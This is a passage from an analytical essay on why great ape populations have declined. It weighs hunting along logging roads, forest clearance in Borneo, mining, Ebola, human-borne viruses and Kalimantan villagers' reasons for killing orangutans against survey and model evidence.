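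Roads make it easier for hunters to reach the apes, so the natural explanation for this pattern is that hunters have killed many of the gorillas that once lived near unguarded roads. Guards deter hunters, but they don't reduce noise or traffic or replace missing trees, so they would not change the pattern if gorillas were avoiding the road itself.

Nobody assigned the guards at random, which weakens this evidence. Governments and companies may have posted them where gorillas were already plentiful, and that could account for some of the difference between guarded and unguarded forest. It is much harder to see how such placement could reverse the effect of roads. The researchers also allowed for tree height, human population and Ebola when they estimated the effect of guards. A trial that posted guards in some forests and not in comparable ones would be more convincing, but the pattern near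 roads is still strong evidence.

Food taboos also suggest that chimpanzees can live alongside quite a lot of people and logging if nobody shoots them. Along the coast of Gabon and in neighbouring parts of the Republic of Congo, people do not eat chimpanzees. Loggers have worked most of this strip several times, yet chimpanzees live wherever forest remains. Strindberg and colleagues compared it with an area of Congo where human influence was low but people did eat chimpanzees. Their model predicted 88 per cent more nests on the Gabon coast at the same level of human influence, and 61 per cent more than in the Congo area even where human influence on the coast was medium to high.

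Logging can still harm chimpanzees, which depend on fruit trees and usually nest high in the canopy. Tree height ranked second among the predictors for them. Strindberg and colleagues cite earlier fieldwork in which chimpanzees were much scarcer in logged than in unlogged forest, even though nobody hunted in either. Gorillas cope better with logging and may prefer somewhat open forest. One logging concession in northern Congo holds about a fifth of all western lowland gorillas.

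Outright clearance had played only a small part in this region by 2013. Governments had allocated less than 1 per cent of the two apes' range to palm oil, although CITES's specialists consider 42 per cent of it suitable for the crop. Cantor's explanation, that people had better uses for the apes' land, therefore doesn't explain these gorillas' decline well. CITES's specialists say the main cause is poaching for meat, followed by disease. Hunters who kill gorillas for meat are using them, which is compatible with indifference, but they almost certainly noticed what they were doing to the gorillas.

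### Common mistakes about causes

Conservation reports usually list the threats to each ape, but such a list is not a breakdown of deaths. CITES's report names poaching, habitat loss and disease for nearly all the African apes, but its editors warn that they cannot compare the threats in numbers. The threat categories also do not match motives. The CITES report uses "poaching" for any illegal killing, including a hunter shooting a gorilla for meat, a farmer killing one that raids crops, and a snare catching an ape by accident. In the terms used here, the first is use, the second is removal, and the third is a side effect if the trapper was after other animals. "Poaching" could therefore refer to very different behaviour from one country to the next.

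Strindberg and colleagues rank conditions by how well they predict differences in density between places, not by how many deaths they cause. A condition that hardly varies cannot predict much. Taboos against eating gorillas cover only about 1 per cent of the gorillas' range, so whether people eat gorillas ranks seventh. If people ate gorillas everywhere, this condition would predict nothing, even if hunting for meat were causing every death.

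People also confuse the rate of loss with the absolute loss. Among the countries with survey data, Cameroon had the steepest decline in gorillas, 21.7 per cent between 2005 and 2013, and the Republic of Congo had the mildest, 18.5 per cent. But Congo began with far more gorillas and lost about 48,900, more than half of the region's total loss, while Cameroon lost about 10,700. Someone who wanted to save as many gorillas as possible would start in Congo, despite its lower rate of decline.

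The same confusion can lead investigators to blame the wrong cause. Imagine 10,000 apes spread evenly over a forest. A disease kills 75 per cent of those in 8 per cent of the forest, and hunters kill 20 per cent of those in the rest. The disease kills 600 apes and the hunters kill 1,840. An investigator who visited the places with the highest death rates would blame disease, although hunters killed three times as many apes. The percentages for the disease match Strindberg and colleagues' model, which predicts 75 per cent fewer gorilla nests in areas that had Ebola, about 8 per cent of the range. Maria Voigt and colleagues similarly found that Borneo's orangutans declined fastest where people cleared the forest, but died in greater numbers where forest remained.

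The percentage killed also depends on the population it is measured against. Meijaard and colleagues estimate that the landslides killed about 11 per cent of the Tapanuli orangutans in the West Block, the part of the forest they studied. Mongabay's *Climate-fueled landslides killed an estimated 58 Tapanuli orangutans, study finds* (2026) puts the same deaths at about 7 per cent of the species.

Population trends have to be measured by comparing estimates made in the same way, because a change in method can look like a change in the population. Before Strindberg and colleagues' study, the usual estimate for western lowland gorillas was 150,000 to 250,000. The study's estimate was much higher because earlier ones had left out apes in unsurveyed forest. The headline of Mongabay's *More gorillas and chimpanzees living in Central Africa's forests than thought* (2018) is accurate, but a reader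 who remembered the old estimate could easily conclude that gorillas were recovering. By the new method, they had declined by about 87,000 in eight years.

The same problem affects Grauer's gorilla. Surveys in 2011–2015 produced an estimate of 3,800, and Senckenberg now reports fewer than 7,000. The Jane Goodall Institute's *Community-led Conservation Promises Potential Hope for Great Apes in DRC* describes the newer figure as a larger estimate than the earlier one, which does not mean the population grew. Measured against the 1990s estimate of 16,900, the newer figure reduces the estimated loss from about 77 per cent to about 60 per cent. The decline is smaller than conservationists had expected, but still steep.

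News reports sometimes present an old count as a recent rise. In October 2026, allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) reported that officials had announced the figure at that year's World Gorilla Day celebrations in Uganda. Xinhua had explained a day earlier that the total comes from the censuses of 2015 and 2018, and that researchers are still analysing the new one. Mountain gorillas have probably increased since then, but the 1,063 figure is not evidence of it. A first count can also be mistaken for evidence of a trend. IBTimes Singapore's *Bwindi Impenetrable National Park Conducts Its First Ever Chimpanzee Census* (2026) reports 426 chimpanzees in the Ugandan park, but that number shows neither growth nor decline because there is no earlier count to compare it with.

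The hardest mistake to avoid is dividing the blame between causes that act together. Suppose 100 gorillas live in a remote forest. Without a road, hunters who walk in kill 5 of them. If a logging company builds a road and nobody guards it, hunters kill 40. Stopping the hunters would have saved all 40, and not building the road would have saved 35. Those add up to 75, though only 40 gorillas died. Most of the deaths required both the road and the hunters, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two. One can only say what would have happened if something had been different. For example, with good enough patrols, the company could have had its road and nearly all the gorillas could have lived.

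Disease and hunting can combine in a similar way. Ebola can kill over 90 per cent of the apes in an area, and Strindberg and colleagues cite an estimate that a population would need 75 to 131 years to recover fully even without poaching. They found no significant recovery in the areas that Ebola had struck. Their model may have been unable to detect small increases, or hunters may have been killing apes as fast as the survivors could replace them. If hunting is the reason, a survey that listed Ebola as the only cause would omit the role of people in preventing recovery.

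The logging road matters most for the question of motive, because the same deaths result from the hunters' use of gorillas and are a side effect of the company's logging. If the company's managers could have paid for guards and knew that hunters would follow the road, their decision not to pay is better evidence of how much they cared about gorillas than the road itself.

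## Harm nobody aimed at: forest clearance and disease

Logging roads lead to gorilla deaths mainly because hunters use them. But clearing a forest, the harm Cantor described, can reduce ape numbers even if nobody shoots at the apes, and so can disease. If clearance and disease had caused most of the decline, the case for indifference would be strong, because people can fell trees or pass on a cold without any motive concerning apes. Researchers have tried to work out how much of the decline clearance explains for one species, the Bornean orangutan.

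### How clearing a forest reduces its apes

Most apes can escape the bulldozers that clear a forest, but they lose the food that grew there. Orangutans eat mostly fruit, from trees that are spread over a wide area and ripen at different times. Meijaard and colleagues put a female's home range at about 500 to 850 hectares and a male's at about 2,500. A 2,000-hectare plantation can therefore replace the entire home ranges of two to four females, or more where ranges overlap. Thinning a forest does less damage, but gaps in the canopy force orangutans to climb down and up again instead of crossing from tree to tree. They have little energy to spare, so the extra climbing and longer trips between fruit trees can reduce births.

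Apes displaced by clearance crowd into forest where other apes already live. More animals then share the same fruit, so mothers grow thin, infants die, and numbers fall slowly. A survey soon after the clearance might find more apes in the remaining forest than before, although the total population has already begun to shrink.

Cleared land also cuts populations off from one another. An isolated group of 60 orangutans with 20 breeding females, each giving birth every eight years, would have two or three births a year. Deaths in a single bad fire season could offset several years of births, and no newcomers would arrive to replace the dead. Borneo's orangutans live in 64 separate populations, and only 38 of these have more than 100 members, the number biologists usually treat as the minimum for long-term survival.

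The remaining apes also meet people more often. A hungry orangutan at the edge of a new plantation finds young palms or somebody's fruit trees to eat, and the owner may shoot it to get rid of it. For the company that cleared the forest, the death is a side effect.

### Where Borneo lost its orangutans

According to *Four Decades of Forest Persistence, Clearance and Logging on Borneo*, natural forest covered about three-quarters of the island in 1973, and 30 per cent of that forest had gone by 2010. People had turned a third of the cleared area into industrial plantations. More than 97 per cent of the clearance took place below 500 metres, in the lowlands where most orangutans live. From these figures alone, one would expect clearance to explain nearly all of the orangutans' decline.

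Voigt, Wich and colleagues (2018) tested that expectation in *Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans*. The researchers, from 38 institutions, pooled foot and helicopter surveys from 1999 to 2015 that recorded 36,555 nests. They used a statistical model to estimate how many orangutans lived in each part of the island and how the number changed, then compared the result with satellite maps of how people had changed the land. Gokkon, in *Ravaged by Deforestation, Borneo Loses Nearly 150,000 Orangutans in 16 Years*, reports that the number of nests per kilometre of survey fell from 22.5 to 10.1. The researchers' central estimate was a loss of 148,500 orangutans, though their title and abstract give the more cautious figure of more than 100,000.

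That loss is larger than earlier estimates of the entire population, which ranged from 54,000 to about 63,000 for 2001–2010. Later surveys found orangutans in many more places, including logged forest and some plantations, so researchers raised their estimates of both the starting population and the number lost.

The percentage decline is less certain than the loss of more than 100,000 animals. CIFOR (2018), the forestry research centre whose maps the team used, reported that half the orangutans had gone and about 70,000 remained. Those figures are inconsistent, because losing 148,500 and keeping 70,000 would be a fall of 68 per cent. *Deforestation projections imply range-wide population decline for critically endangered Bornean orangutan* (Voigt, Kühl and colleagues, 2022) gives the decline over the same years as 30 per cent.

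About 99,500 orangutans on the central estimate, or 67 per cent of the total loss, disappeared from primary forest and selectively logged forest. Numbers fell most steeply, by 63 to 75 per cent, on deforested or planted land in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, and in the Malaysian state of Sabah, but far fewer orangutans lived there to begin with. Cleared land accounts for at most a third of the loss, and Voigt and colleagues describe its share as small.

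Orangutans in Borneo declined even in standing forest, where their numbers should have held steady, or risen for a while as others arrived from cleared land, if habitat loss were the main cause. The researchers concluded that killing for food, for the pet trade and in conflicts over crops must have played a large part. They reasoned partly by elimination, since nobody had found epidemics in Borneo like those that strike African apes. The inference is reasonable, but a model of nest densities cannot show how any particular orangutan died. In the journal's press release, *In 16 years, Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans* (2018), Serge Wich, one of the study's leaders, added that orangutans can survive to some extent in a patchwork of forest and plantations, "but only when they are not killed."

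The comparison may still understate the effect of land use, because it sorts losses by where they happened. If a female loses her range to a plantation, moves into adjacent forest and starves or is shot there, her death counts as a loss in standing forest. So does the death of a female whose forest still has its canopy but has lost its best fruit trees to loggers. Roads built for timber or palm oil also bring hunters into uncleared forest, as they do in central Africa.

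Santika, Ancrenaz and colleagues (2017), in *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo*, found signs of such indirect effects. They combined nest counts with interviews about orangutan sightings in 540 villages and estimated that the population had fallen by 25 per cent in ten years. Orangutans survived better where there was more forest, and worse where companies had recently converted the surrounding forest to industrial agriculture. Researchers had earlier found in fieldwork that people killed more orangutans in conflicts near such land.

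Orangutans were most abundant in places with moderate rain, but their survival was also worst there. Moderate rain suits crops too, so people and orangutans were competing for the same land. These are all correlations, and growing villages might cause both the clearing and the killing. Even so, the deaths in standing forest probably had something to do with the clearance nearby.

As with the logging road and its hunters, clearance and killing both contributed to some of the 99,500 losses. Voigt and colleagues' result rules out the idea that most of Borneo's orangutans died simply because their forest was cleared, without anybody noticing them.

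Forest clearance could account for a larger share of orangutan losses in future. Voigt and colleagues' 2022 study projected forest loss up to 2032 from the pattern of earlier loss, including how close each piece of forest was to cleared land. Borneo lost about 60,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2017, and the model predicts that it will lose another 74,000, where 26,200 orangutans live. About 15,400 of these orangutans live in forest that governments have set aside for timber or oil palm plantations, or that is neither protected nor under concession. The projection assumes business as usual, so a change in policy or in the price of palm oil could make it wrong, and it doesn't account for the killing of orangutans.

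By contrast, 96 per cent of the orangutans in logging concessions live in forest that the model predicts is unlikely to disappear. A company that expects to harvest timber again has a reason to keep the forest standing. Like that of the apes on unprofitable plots in the invented forest, the safety of these orangutans does not depend on the owner's affection, and they would be in danger if another use of the land became more profitable.

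### Africa's shrinking range and its mines

Western chimpanzees have also declined far more than their range has. Their numbers fell by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2014 while their range shrank by 20 per cent, according to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*. On these figures, their average density in the remaining range fell by three-quarters. Lost range alone cannot explain that, although people may have thinned or broken up much of the forest within the range.

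Junker and colleagues (2012), in *Recent decline in suitable environmental conditions for African great apes*, measured the loss of suitable conditions rather than the loss of apes. They estimated that between the 1990s and the 2000s the area with suitable conditions shrank by 59 per cent for Cross River gorillas, 52 per cent for eastern gorillas, 29 per cent for bonobos and 11 per cent for western chimpanzees. They counted human pressure as part of the conditions, so an area could become unsuitable while its trees were still standing.

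In *Predicting range shifts of African apes under global change scenarios*, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) related more than 5,000 records of apes to climate, habitat and human population, then used forecasts of all three to predict where apes could live in 2050. If apes cannot move to new areas, the researchers predict that they will lose on average 85 per cent of their range in the better scenario and 94 per cent in the worse one. Even if protected areas kept all their apes, the losses outside those areas would still be 50 and 61 per cent.

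Some places that are unsuitable today would become suitable, but the researchers doubt that apes could reach them in time. Apes spread slowly, and farms and towns may lie in the way. The forecasts estimate where apes could live, so they can't be converted directly into numbers of deaths. An ape might survive in habitat rated as poor, and hunters might wipe out the apes in habitat rated as good.

Mining adds to the pressure. Re:wild's *New research shows more than one-third of Africa’s great apes face risks* describes a 2024 study, also led by Jessica Junker, of existing and planned industrial mines in 17 African countries. The study considered direct effects, such as cleared land, noise and light, within 10 kilometres of each site, and indirect effects, such as new roads and the arrival of people looking for work, within 50 kilometres. Nearly 180,000 gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos live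 in these zones, more than a third of all the apes in Africa. In Guinea, the zones may contain up to 83 per cent of the apes. Inside Climate News' *The Global Mining Boom Puts African Great Apes at Greater Risk* reports that about 80 per cent of West Africa's apes live within the 50-kilometre zone.

These figures count apes that live near mines, whether or not the mines have harmed them. Only about 1 per cent of the records in IUCN's database of ape surveys come from mining areas, because companies seldom share what they find.

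In *Mining triggers extensive additional deforestation in sub-Saharan Africa*, Morton, Bousfield and colleagues (2026) tracked dense forest around 16,627 clusters of mines between 2001 and 2020, comparing places where mining had begun with places where it had not yet started. For every hectare that a mine cleared for its own pits and waste, people cleared another 34 nearby within five years, mostly for farms. This additional clearing decreased with distance from the mine.

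| Distance from the mine | Extra forest lost after ten years (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 8.0 |
| 1–5 km | 3.6 |
| 5–10 km | 1.9 |
| 10–20 km | 1.1 |

Apes at the outer edge of a 50-kilometre zone around a mine probably face little extra forest clearance, though hunters who arrive with the mine may travel further than farmers do. Near the mine, the people it attracts are a larger danger than the mine itself, so a company that assesses only the land inside its fence will miss most of the damage.

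### From a car buyer to a cleared forest

Buying a car in Europe can contribute to the loss of chimpanzee habitat in Guinea. The carmaker buys steel from a mill, which buys iron ore. If enough people want steel, the price of ore rises until a company finds it worthwhile to open a deposit in Guinea, home to almost two-thirds of the world's western chimpanzees. The company needs a railway to carry the ore to a port, so its crews clear a strip of forest for the track. Popular Science's *Mining of materials needed for ‘green revolution’ puts great ape population at* includes a photograph of chimpanzee habitat in Guinea cleared for such a railway.

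Morton and colleagues estimate that African iron mines lead to the loss of an extra 14.5 percentage points of forest within a kilometre and an extra 9.7 points at 10 to 20 kilometres, a wider reach than they found for any other mineral. People who come to work at the mines need food and clear fields to grow it. Roads built for the mines also help hunters reach the chimpanzees.

The car buyer wants transport, the mill's owner wants ore and the farming family wants a field. Until a hunter arrives, nobody in the chain wants anything from the chimpanzees or has any reason to be rid of them. One car more or less would not change the company's plans, and nobody could match a particular car to a particular strip of forest. The deposit is worth opening only because many people buy cars, just as higher profits made more plots worth clearing in the invented forest.

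Batteries are a more familiar but weaker example of harm to apes. Battery makers need cobalt and copper, and mines for these metals are associated with some of the heaviest forest loss within a kilometre, about 15 percentage points. The Democratic Republic of Congo produced 80 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2024, but most of it comes from the far south-east, a long way from the forests where bonobos and gorillas live.

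### The Tapanuli orangutan

At Batang Toru in northern Sumatra, researchers have separated the forest loss caused directly by large companies from the loss that resulted from their arrival. The forest is home to nearly all Tapanuli orangutans, and most public argument about it has concerned a gold mine, a hydroelectric dam and a geothermal plant. Rachakonda Sreekar and colleagues found that Batang Toru lost 7,659 hectares of forest between 2000 and 2023, about 5 per cent of the total, according to their summary in the University of Queensland's *Multiple threats endanger the world’s rarest great ape* (2026). Small-scale farming and logging accounted for around 70 per cent of the loss. Mines and energy projects directly cleared only 486 hectares, according to Infobae's *La razón por la que el orangután de Tapanuli es considerado el* (2026).

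Yearly forest loss in Batang Toru nevertheless rose from about 177 hectares to about 502 after 2012, when work on the big projects was getting under way. To test whether the projects had caused the rise, the researchers compared Batang Toru with a composite built from data on other, similar species-rich parts of Sumatra. Batang Toru lost 3,472 hectares more than the composite. If the composite is a fair guide, the projects led to about seven times as much clearance as they carried out themselves. The method cannot rule out that some other local change at around the same time contributed. Crop prices, for instance, matter to the farmers, who have been clearing rubber trees to plant bananas because rubber no longer pays.

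The effect of clearance on the orangutans themselves is harder to measure. *Declining Orangutans Population in the Unprotected Forest of Batang Toru* compares two surveys of Hopong, a forest there, and finds that density fell from 0.7 to 0.4 orangutans per square kilometre between 2008 and 2015 as people cleared land for houses, roads and farms. The surveyors counted only 43 nests in the first survey and 37 in the second, so the size of the fall is very uncertain.

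The cyclone of November 2025 caused landslides that killed an estimated 58 orangutans. Whether people contributed to those deaths is disputed. Mongabay's *After Cyclone Senyar, Indonesia probes whether development amplified scale of disaster* (2026) reports that scientists and activists largely blame decades of upland clearing for how destructive the floods and landslides were. Meijaard and colleagues attribute the damage to the orangutans' forest to the rain itself, and argue that beyond a certain intensity of rain even old-growth forest cannot hold a steep slope. Trees covered 99.3 per cent of their study area just before the storm, so local clearance is a poor explanation for most of the landslides there, though it may explain more of the flooding downstream.

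Climate change links people to the deaths less directly. Meijaard and colleagues cite an estimate that warming had made extreme rain in the region 9 to 50 per cent heavier. No one can tell how many of the 58 would have survived a weaker storm. If some would have, then people all over the world, almost none of whom had heard of a Tapanuli orangutan, contributed to their deaths by burning fossil fuels.

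The government showed some concern for the forest, but other interests also shaped its response. It ordered eight companies to stop work and, in January 2026, revoked permits for the dam and the gold mine. Inside Climate News' *Indonesia Revokes Permit for Chinese-Built Dam Threatening Ape Species* reports that the environment ministry also sued six companies for about $285 million. By March the ministry had approved the mine's return under tighter oversight, and The Star's *Martabe gold mine to restart in middle of May* (2026) reports that the owner planned to resume production in mid-May. At the end of May, the energy ministry was trying to speed up the dam as a source of renewable power, according to Petromindo's *Energy ministry seeks faster completion of Batang Toru hydropower project* (2026).

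*Corporations and banks seal the fate of Tapanuli orangutans* (2026), by Rainforest Rescue, a campaign group that opposes both projects, notes that the dam's builders must put up bridges for orangutans across roads and clearings. The builders also agreed to pay a fine of about $12.7 million for damage to the watershed. An indifferent government would have had no reason to ask for the bridges, but this one was not concerned enough to stop a dam that was almost finished.

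The Jakarta Post's *Forest loss, wildfires put orangutans at high extinction risk* (2026) reports that two environmental groups put the number of surviving Tapanuli orangutans at 658 in October 2026. It says that "at least 58" had died in the disaster, but 58 is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and rescuers had reported finding only one body. Nobody knows the exact number of survivors, but the danger doesn't depend on it, because population models suggest that a sustained extra loss of more than 1 per cent a year, six or seven orangutans, would eventually wipe out the species.

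### Ebola

Disease has killed African apes faster than forest clearance has. Bermejo and colleagues were following gorillas they knew individually at the Lossi sanctuary in the Republic of Congo when Ebola arrived in 2002. Within months, 130 of the 143 gorillas in their study groups had disappeared (*Ebola Outbreak Killed 5000 Gorillas*, 2006). The virus returned a year later and killed 91 of 95 in other groups. At Lokoué, a forest clearing in the same country, Caillaud and colleagues (2006) estimated that Ebola killed 97 per cent of gorillas living in groups and 77 per cent of solitary males. The difference suggests that gorillas catch Ebola from one another as well as from the animal that carries it between outbreaks, probably a bat.

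It is much less clear whether people have anything to do with these outbreaks. Olivero and colleagues (2017) found in *Recent loss of closed forests is associated with Ebola virus disease outbreaks* that outbreaks at the edges of the rainforest were more likely in places that had lost forest in the previous two years. Clearing might push bats and other animals closer together, or bring people into contact with them. But the study covered outbreaks in people, which doctors are more likely to notice near farms and roads. The gorillas at Lossi lived in remote forest that few people had disturbed. In Gabon and Congo, several human outbreaks began when hunters caught the virus by handling dead apes or other animals.

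Researchers also disagree about how Ebola moves through a region. Walsh and colleagues (2005), in *Wave-Like Spread of Ebola Zaire*, argued that the virus had recently advanced across central Africa from one place to the next. Leroy and colleagues (2004) had found several strains in the same region and concluded that the virus had entered apes and people many times. If the virus advances as a wave, vaccinating apes in its path might stop it. If it keeps spilling over from bats, local disturbance could matter more, though people might still have little influence over when spillovers happen.

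Until someone settles this, Ebola deaths should not count as harm people did to apes, even as a side effect. At least for the gorillas of western equatorial Africa, these deaths are evidence against the first part of the claim, that apes declined because of what humans did. Hunting can still slow the survivors' recovery.

### Viruses that people carry

Common human respiratory viruses are different because researchers can often trace the infection to people. In the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, chimpanzees that scientists had studied for years began to cough, and some died, in outbreaks in 1999, 2004 and 2006. *Pandemic human viruses cause decline of endangered great apes* (Köndgen et al., 2008) reports that tissue from the dead animals contained two viruses that give most people no more than a bad cold. The strains were closely related to those then circulating in human epidemics worldwide.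 The worst outbreak killed nearly a fifth of the chimpanzees in a study group. The only people in regular close contact with these animals were researchers and their assistants.

Other sites have had similar outbreaks. The table sets them beside the Ebola deaths at Lossi.

| Place and date | Virus | Deaths among known apes |
|---|---|---|
| Lossi, Republic of Congo, 2002–2003 | Ebola | 130 of 143 gorillas (91%) |
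| Lossi, 2003–2004 | Ebola | 91 of 95 gorillas (96%) |
| Taï, Côte d'Ivoire, worst outbreak | Human respiratory viruses | Nearly 20% of a chimpanzee group |
| Volcanoes National Park, Rwanda, 2009 | Human metapneumovirus | 2 of 12 mountain gorillas (17%) |
| Kanyawara, Uganda, 2013 | Human rhinovirus C, a cause of colds | 5 of 56 chimpanzees (9%) |
| Ngogo, Uganda, 2016–2017 | Human metapneumovirus | About 12% of the chimpanzees |

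The Rwandan figures come from Palacios and colleagues (2011), the Kanyawara figures from Scully and colleagues (2018) and the Ngogo figures from Negrey and colleagues (2019). Researchers usually learn of such outbreaks only where they watch apes every day, so the record over-represents apes that meet scientists and tourists and includes no death rate for the far larger number that nobody watches. The route of infection is less certain in Uganda than at Taï, since a virus might have reached the chimpanzees through villagers or another animal.

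In *Consequences of Non-Intervention for Infectious Disease in African Great Apes*, Ryan and Walsh (2011) used a population model of a well-studied group of gorillas to estimate how long recovery from disease would take. The gorillas would need 5 years to regain their former number after a mild respiratory outbreak that killed 4 per cent of them, and 131 years after an Ebola outbreak that killed 96 per cent.

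The longer recovery time, 131 years, leaves little room for further losses. A population reduced to 4 per cent of its former size has to grow 25-fold to recover, which over 131 years requires growth of about 2.5 per cent a year. If hunters took an extra 1 per cent of the animals each year, growth would drop to about 1.5 per cent and recovery would take roughly 218 years. Even mild respiratory outbreaks become serious if each one comes before the population has recovered from the last.

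The people who brought the viruses to Taï were not indifferent to chimpanzees, and several had spent much of their careers studying them. Under the absence test, researchers oddly fall into the same group as meat hunters, because both would be worse off without apes. But the infection did not help the research. The researchers wanted the chimpanzees alive, and the deaths were a side effect of getting close enough to watch them.

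Tourists often know the danger too. Guides in Uganda's Bwindi national park tell visitors to stay at least seven metres from mountain gorillas. When Weber, Kalema-Zikusoka and Stevens (2020) observed 53 treks there, visitors came within three metres on average. Sometimes the gorillas approached them, but visitors also moved closer for a better look or a photograph. Most had paid a great deal to be there, and a visitor with no symptoms has little reason to think standing a few metres closer could kill a gorilla.

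Keeping everybody away would not necessarily save more apes. [The Taï surveys also found less poaching around the research site], and gorilla tourism helps pay for guards.

 

Scientists at Taï responded to the deaths by wearing masks, keeping further back and quarantining before they entered the forest. The people who infected the chimpanzees that died in 1999 had wanted them to live, but the scientists could take these precautions only once they knew how the animals were dying.

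## Apes killed on purpose: meat, trade, crops and fear

Orangutans have disappeared even from parts of Borneo where the forest still stands. Researchers blame killing mainly because they have found no other explanation, which cannot establish who killed the apes or why. In April 2008, conservation organisations began asking villagers who lived near orangutans across Kalimantan.

### What the villagers said

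Over the next year and a half, interviewers spoke to 6,983 people in 687 villages, as Meijaard, Buchori and colleagues (2011) describe in *Quantifying Killing of Orangutans and Human-Orangutan Conflict in Kalimantan, Indonesia*. The researchers had drawn the villages at random from the 1,717 in or near the orangutan's range, leaving out some national parks. Interviewers showed each person photographs of nine mammals. For questions about orangutans, the researchers used only the answers of "reliable respondents", people who recognised an orangutan and at least one of two other local primates.

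Of the 4,732 reliable respondents who said whether they had ever killed an orangutan, 232, or about one in twenty, said they had. Nearly nine in ten of those had killed only one or two, but one person reported killing 70 and another 100.

The researchers first estimated how many orangutans were killed each year from respondents' reports of their own kills. They divided each person's lifetime total by the years since he turned 13, so a man of 43 who had killed three orangutans would count as 0.1 killings a year. Scaled up to all the men in the orangutan's range, this gave an average of 1,950 to 3,100 killings a year over the respondents' lifetimes.

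They also asked about killings around the village in the previous year. Adding up all the reports gave about 1,800, a high estimate because several people might have described the same animal. Averaging the answers within each village gave a low estimate of about 750. Massingham, Meijaard and colleagues (2023), who returned to some of the villages for *Killing of orangutans in Kalimantan*, quote a lower version of this range, 630 to 1,357.

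The estimate for the previous year may be lower than the lifetime average because fewer orangutans were left to kill. People may also admit an old killing more readily than a recent one, or misremember when it happened. All the estimates leave out anyone who reported more than 20 killings, so that one man's account can't distort the total. But if specialist hunters did kill dozens of orangutans each, the estimates are too low.

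It is harder to know whether respondents were honest, and nobody went back to check their answers. Killing orangutans is illegal in Indonesia, and 73 per cent of respondents said they knew that, so many had a reason to keep quiet. Others may have boasted. Among reliable respondents who had seen orangutans near their village, 8 per cent of those who said the law protected the animals reported killing one, compared with 19 per cent of those who said it did not. The law may have deterred people, or some who had killed orangutans may have falsely claimed not to know about it.

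Many people in Indonesia did not believe the results. A forestry ministry spokesman called them "bombastic" (Davis, Mengersen and colleagues, 2013, *It's Not Just Conflict That Motivates Killing of Orangutans*). Representatives of the Dayak, the indigenous peoples of Borneo's interior, said that people almost never killed orangutans unless the animals threatened them. Even some of the scientists who had helped organise the interviews had doubts.

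Davis and colleagues reply that killing on this scale is easy to overlook. Spread over 1,717 villages, 750 to 1,800 deaths a year is about one per village every one to two years. The same villagers may kill a thousand times as many pigs, deer and monkeys. A hunter could therefore sincerely say that his village hardly ever kills orangutans, even if the killing is more than the orangutan population can sustain.

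### The reasons for 328 killings

Davis and colleagues went back to the interviews to find out why people had killed orangutans. Among the reliable respondents, 143 had killed at least one orangutan and given a usable reason, and together they had killed 328. The researchers divided the reasons into "conflict" and "non-conflict", which doesn't match the distinction between use and removal, so the table below sorts the same killings by what the killer wanted.

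| Way of causing harm | Reason given | Orangutans | Villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Food | 146 | 80 |
| Use | Other trade in animals or meat | 66 | 3 |
| Use | Traditional medicine | 24 | 5 |
| Use | Capture of young | 6 | 5 |
| Removal | Fear or self-defence | 29 | 22 |
| Removal | Damage to crops | 25 | 12 |
| Removal | Payment | 6 | 2 |
| Removal | Interruption of forestry work | 3 | 3 |
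| Accident or chance | Killed while hunting other animals | 14 | 7 |
| Sport | Hunting for fun | 9 | 4 |

Of the 328 deaths, 242 (74 per cent) are classed as use and 63 (19 per cent) as removal. Some of these classifications are debatable. A mother killed for her infant is strictly a case of removal, as in the earlier example of the trafficker, but moving those six animals would lower the share for use only to 72 per cent. A paid killing could fit either category, because the person paying probably wants to be rid of the orangutan, while the person paid would have earned nothing without it. The 14 deaths during other hunts include accidents, such as an orangutan caught in a snare, as well as deliberate shootings by men who came across an orangutan while looking for pigs.

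The figure for trade is fragile because three people account for all 66 deaths. If one of them had exaggerated, or if the interviewers had visited a different village, the total could have been very different. Davis and colleagues excluded a man who said he had killed 100 orangutans for traditional medicine. Including him raises the share of orangutans killed for use to 80 per cent.

| Which killings are counted | Use | Removal | Accident or chance | Sport |
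|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 328 orangutans | 74% | 19% | 4% | 3% |
| With the excluded hunter's 100 | 80% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Without the three traders' 66 | 67% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Each of the 143 villagers counted once | 65% | 27% | 5% | 3% |

Use remains well ahead in every version, but these percentages cover only the killings that people described to the interviewers, not all killings in Kalimantan. When Davis and colleagues scaled up the answers to allow for the number of men in each province, conflict killings made up a larger share. Non-conflict killings, which include accidents and sport as well as use, fell from 81 per cent of the 328 to about 54 per cent of the scaled-up totals, or about 62 per cent on the slightly different figures in the paper's abstract. Across Kalimantan, then, removal may have killed nearly as many orangutans as use did.

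Another weakness is that the researchers discarded some answers. In Meijaard and colleagues' first analysis of the interviews, the reason was unknown for 41 per cent of the people who had killed an orangutan, and only 14 per cent said they had done it for food. Yet when people explained killings in their village, which others might have committed, 54 per cent mentioned food. Meijaard and colleagues suspect that people were vague about their own killings because they knew that killing orangutans was illegal.

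Davis and colleagues excluded everyone who answered "other" or "don't know". They found that people who refused to give a reason did not differ significantly from the rest in religion, ethnic group or province, so their motives are less likely to have been very different. But some of the killers in the first analysis mentioned traps or falling trees, so the excluded answers may have included more side effects than the table does.

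### Whether the killers hated orangutans

Davis and colleagues had no category for hatred, so their table would record a man who shot an orangutan in a rage over his ruined durians as a farmer protecting his crop. In *Orangutan killing and trade in Indonesia*, Sherman, Voigt and colleagues (2022) list both retaliation and killing in advance to prevent damage among the reasons people kill orangutans. Shooting an orangutan only to punish it for eating fruit is closer to hostility than shooting it to remove a threat to the crop, but farmers who did either would probably give an interviewer the same answer.

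The table puts a rough upper limit on the share of killings that were hostile. If every killing over crops or for sport had been hostile, hostility would account for 34 deaths, or about 10 per cent. The true share is probably much lower. Most farmers who shoot crop-raiding animals want to protect the crop, and one man who had killed an orangutan for sport said only that he had tried it "for fun", which suggests that he enjoyed the hunt rather than wanted orangutans to suffer.

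How people acted when they had a grievance is better evidence than their explanations. Of the respondents whose crops were raided by orangutans, 46 per cent said they tried to chase or scare the animals away, and only 5 per cent said they killed them or tried to. Crop raiding did make killing more likely: 23 per cent of the people who reported it had killed an orangutan at some time, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not. But if people hated orangutans, far more of those with raided crops would surely have killed one.

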